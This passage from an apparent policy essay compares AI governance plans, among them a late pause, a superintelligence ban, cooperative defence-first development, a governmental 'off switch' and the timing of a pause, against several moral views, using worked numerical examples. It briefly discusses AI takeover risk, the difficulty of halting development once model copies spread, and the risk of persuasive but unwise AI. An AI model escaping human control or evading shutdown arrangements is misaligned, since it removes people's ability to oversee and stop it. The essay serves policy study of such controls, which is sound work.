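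This is encouraging for the late pause in one respect, because tests on a finished system stopped a launch the company wanted. But OpenAI held back only one product, and it had released GPT-6 Astra and two other new models that same month. Under a late pause, OpenAI would have to hold back its best systems for a year or more while competitors decided whether to do the same. No binding international limit would restrain those competitors, and Scher and colleagues, who have drafted one, say the political will for it does not yet exist.

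### Banning only superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that leading figures want controllable AI tools for health, energy and education rather than superintelligence.

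People with very different values can clearly sign the same one-sentence statement, but it is less clear that they would accept the same treaty, since the statement doesn't specify who would enforce the ban or how. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would enforce such a ban with much the same controls on chips and training as an open-ended halt. It would leave existing systems in use but forbid research that makes general AI more capable.

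This plan gives a longtermist most of what she wants. A ban with the statement's conditions for lifting it is also better than an open-ended halt, although the public might never support lifting it, even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe.

On the person-affecting view, the case for a halt depends on what narrow AI can do for medicine. In the running example, an ordinary lifespan is worth 50 on a scale where a timely superintelligence is worth 100. If narrow AI raised that 50 to about 80, the halt would rank above both the race and diffusion. That gain is about three fifths of the benefit that people expect from superintelligence. Bostrom doubts that even near-human-level AI would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments must go through trials and then reach billions of people.

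A partialist whose country is behind in AI can welcome the ban. An American partialist has less reason to, because her country would have to give up its lead, which Scher and colleagues list among the drawbacks of their plan. She may still support the ban if she thinks the race would ruin her country anyway.

The libertarian who objects to coercion has the strongest complaint, because the ban restricts what people may study as well as what they may build. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that the alternative is worse for liberty, since a company that built a superintelligence it could control might leave that power with ten people or fewer. A libertarian who finds this likely should lower her score for the race, but the ban is still just as coercive, and she can still prefer diffusion.

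### Cooperative development with defence first

This plan is a more organized version of diffusion, in which several careful developers keep working under shared rules. They might use each new system to repair software, design vaccines or help governments predict how crises will unfold. They could also serve the markets that less trustworthy systems would otherwise serve. Governments would keep people in charge of important decisions for as long as possible.

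In the running example, this is diffusion with a lower risk of extinction. If nobody were coerced, cooperation would have to lower that risk from 22 per cent to about 17 per cent to match the late pause's 73.5, assuming every safe outcome became proportionally more likely. If the shared rules brought a 40 per cent chance of coercion, the risk would have to fall to about 15 per cent.

Someone who holds the person-affecting view would be happy with such a plan, because medicine would arrive sooner and more safely. The partialist would gain a little from the extra safety but would still have to share the lead. The longtermist would accept it if the risk fell that far.

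Scher and colleagues don't think defence would keep up with attack. Attack may stay much cheaper than defence for some technologies, such as biological weapons. Even where defence wins in the end, there may be a dangerous period first. For example, AI could learn to break into power grids before anyone has used it to secure them all. They think a superintelligence would almost certainly invent at least one catastrophic technology that nobody could defend against. That is a forecast, but one such technology would defeat the plan.

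Cooperation between governments is another version. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (80,000 Hours, 2026), MacAskill says that a coalition of democracies would be safer than an American project. Any one democracy might become authoritarian during the transition, but five are unlikely to do so together, and none would want an AI that helped another member's leader seize power. If each had an independent 20 per cent chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance of all five doing so would be about 0.03 per cent. The chances would not be independent, since the same technology would tempt every government at once, but the coalition would still be safer than a single country.

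The interviewer objected that such a coalition might have to shut down its competitors, which would also concentrate power. MacAskill agreed that this was the main worry. He mostly presents the coalition as an alternative to a project run by the United States alone. A partialist in a smaller member country would make the same comparison, but a libertarian would compare the coalition with private development and like it much less.

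### Building the means to halt

A planner can also prepare for a halt without starting one. MIRI uses the term "off switch" for the technical, legal and institutional arrangements that would let humanity shut down dangerous AI projects and check that none were continuing in secret. In testimony on openparliament.ca, Malo Bourgon of MIRI told Canadian members of parliament that the world needs this capability so that it has the option of stopping.

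Someone who holds the person-affecting view can accept an off switch because it doesn't delay anyone's medicine until it is used. A partialist may accept it because inspectors would check rival countries as well as her own. A libertarian would dislike having to register chips, though she would dislike a ban on research more, and would worry that a government with an off switch would be tempted to use it.

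Preparation may have to start soon. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 developments that could make a later halt harder and sorts them by how easily governments could reverse them. Governments could still persuade a state that had refused inspections to accept them, or reduce the political influence of AI companies. It would be difficult to find chips that had spread around the world, and almost impossible to undo progress in algorithms or the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model.

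Dangerous models are hard to undo because a developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 processors to train a leading model, but only a few to run it. The top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, so a government that deleted a dangerous model would struggle to prove to its rivals that no copies were left. A fixed limit on the computing power used for training would also soon let dangerous systems through, because better algorithms reduce the amount needed. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. Even at the slowest rate, a developer could match a system three years later using a twenty-seventh of the original computing power.

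An off switch also needs agreed triggers, which company policies can leave vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of these policies, scored one company's pause policy at 25 per cent. The company had promised to "pause development when necessary" without defining when that would be.

Better wording would solve only part of the problem, because the four views imply different triggers. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, existing people would launch once it is below about 19 per cent in Bostrom's basic model. A longtermist would keep the switch off until the risk was far lower. Both sides could agree to build the switch and still disagree about when to use it, so they would do better to settle at least a provisional risk threshold first.

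Finke examined eight arms-control and environmental agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found that none gave specific conditions for ending the treaty altogether. Finke recommends that an agreement to halt AI development start with a fixed period, during which a new organization works out when development could safely resume. States could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about how long the fastest builders have taken to finish a leading data centre.

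A fixed end date, an expert council and a right to withdraw make a permanent halt to AI development less likely, but each has a weakness. Companies that expect the pause to end on a set date can prepare to race as soon as it does. An expert council could decide when to end the pause instead, but governments may weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the experts and refuse to follow the council's decision. A right to withdraw lets any major power end the agreement, so it guards against the permanent halt that worries longtermists by making the agreement more likely to collapse.

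### Waiting to learn which values are right

So far the planner's credences have stayed fixed. If she might learn more about morality later, she has another reason to keep her options open.

Suppose that only the original three plans are available, and that she expects further debate to move her credence in the longtermist view from 0.40 to either 0.60 or 0.20, with equal chances. Her other credences change in proportion. If she chooses now, she picks diffusion, which is worth 56.5. If she waits, she will choose the halt (worth 60) if her credence rises, or the race (worth 68) if it falls. Waiting is worth 64 on average before subtracting any loss from the delay, so she should wait if that loss is less than 7.5 points.

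If the late pause is also available, the same debate has no value to her, because she would choose the late pause either way. It would score 74 in the first case and 73 in the second. Moral information is valuable only if it could change what she does, and a good compromise makes such a change less likely.

Learning more about which values are right helps a planner only if she can still act on what she learns. If she launches a superintelligence and later becomes more of a longtermist, she can't go back to halting, but if she halts, she can usually launch later. This favours reversible steps even before she knows which way her views will change. However, delay isn't fully reversible on the person-affecting view, because some of the existing people it is concerned with will die in the meantime. Delay without any controls can also remove the option of halting, since algorithms keep improving.

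MacAskill calls a society that has kept its options open a "viatopia". *Viatopia* (2026), published by Forethought, the research group where he works, defines it as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". He compares it to a teenager who gets a good education before choosing a career. Earlier designs for a perfect society look terrible to us now, so he thinks ours would probably look terrible to our descendants. He also thinks dealing with problems one at a time isn't enough, because the AI transition will bring many huge ones at once and people will need some way to decide which come first.

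He suggests that such a society would be wealthy and scientifically knowledgeable, face very little risk of catastrophe, and be able to avoid war and make trades. It would also encourage people to reflect on their values and let better arguments win over time. One form viatopia could take is the "long reflection" he had earlier proposed with Toby Ord, a stable period in which humanity would work out what a good future is before trying to build it.

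People who hold any of the four views can find something to like in this list, but it doesn't settle which plan to choose. MacAskill asks whether we should speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security, but he doesn't answer in the essay.

### Pausing now or at human level

MacAskill has said elsewhere that he favours slowing AI down, and in particular pausing when it reaches about human level. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI and philosophy, wants a pause now. Both worry about problems besides AI takeover, such as how to treat conscious AI systems and how to stop a few people from seizing power.

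MacAskill thinks the value of extra time grows no faster than its logarithm, so each doubling is worth at most as much as the last. Stretching the most rapid period of AI progress from six months to a year would then be worth at least as much as stretching it from ten years to 20, and would be far easier.

Dai replies that a good future may require us to solve several problems. In an example adapted from his, the chance of solving one problem is 50 per cent with no pause, 75 per cent after ten years and 87.5 per cent after 20, so the second decade adds half as much as the first. But if we have to solve four such problems, the chance of success rises from 6 to 32 to 59 per cent, and the second decade adds slightly more than the first. This supports a long pause if the problems are separate and all essential. MacAskill's point is stronger if solving only some of them is still worth a lot.

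They also disagree about how much AI would help. Another defender of the later pause thought it might be ten times as useful as an earlier one, because AI could do much of the research by then. This defender also thought a pause just after GPT-4 would have achieved almost nothing. People may also be willing to pause only once, though Dai doubts this because a first pause could create the institutions and precedent for a second.

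He also expects AI to be worse at philosophy than at mathematics or programming, because developers can't easily check philosophical answers and so can't train for them. An AI that is persuasive but unwise could even set philosophy back. If he is right, a planner who waits for AI to help with moral uncertainty may get confident nonsense. The defender of the later pause thought AI had been fairly good at philosophy so far, though this is hard to check.

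Bostrom's windfall is the best argument for MacAskill's side, since researchers can study a dangerous system only once it exists. But Barnett and Scher and colleagues think a pause is so hard to enforce because the system already exists. Governments would have to control everyone who might run a copy, instead of a few large training centres. A planner who expects the first human-level systems to stay in a few secure laboratories should lean towards the late pause. If she expects copies to leak, she should lean towards stopping earlier, or at least have the off switch ready before those systems arrive.

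### Will later people use the time well?

The case for keeping options open assumes that later decision-makers will be wiser, or at least no worse. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that people probably won't come to agree on the right values, even with superintelligent advisers.

People's agreement today on things like health and wealth is weak evidence that they will agree later, because these are useful for almost any goal. As people become able to get exactly what they want, someone who values pleasure and someone who values the satisfaction of preferences may want very different worlds. Many people also don't want to change their values. Politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook, and people may choose AI advisers in the same way.

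Great wealth might make people more generous, since most people can usefully spend only so much on themselves. The evidence so far is not very encouraging, as billionaires give away only about 6 per cent of what their fortunes would earn at a 5 per cent return. A pause doesn't guarantee any reflection, because a government could spend the whole time preparing to win the race afterwards.

Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about compromise. Suppose most people want a pleasant, familiar kind of society, and a small group wants to fill the universe with as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. People who value bliss and people who value wisdom could also use the same resources, by agreeing to create beings with plenty of both. Superintelligent negotiators might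 find many such deals and make them binding.

In the running example, a trade between the person-affecting and longtermist views looks promising once the transition is over, because existing people need only a tiny part of the universe to live very long and happy lives. A deal is harder to strike between two groups that want to use every galaxy in different ways.

Threats could ruin these bargains. If one group cares about animals and another doesn't, the second can threaten to mistreat animals unless the first gives in to its demands. On views that count suffering more heavily than happiness, carrying out even a few threats could destroy most of the future's value. Trade also fails if power is so concentrated that most moral views have nobody to bargain for them, or if a majority bans things that only a minority values. MacAskill estimates that a future in which humanity survives will have,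 on average, 5 to 10 per cent of the value it could have. Before he considered arguments like these, his estimate was below 1 per cent.

The hope of later compromise is therefore a reason to prefer plans that keep power spread out over a race that leaves one government in control. It may also be a reason to start bargaining early. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that the same bargaining procedure can give different results at different times. While people are still fairly poor, many would settle for comfort and security, which will be cheap to provide after the transition, but once they have those, they may start to want galaxies.
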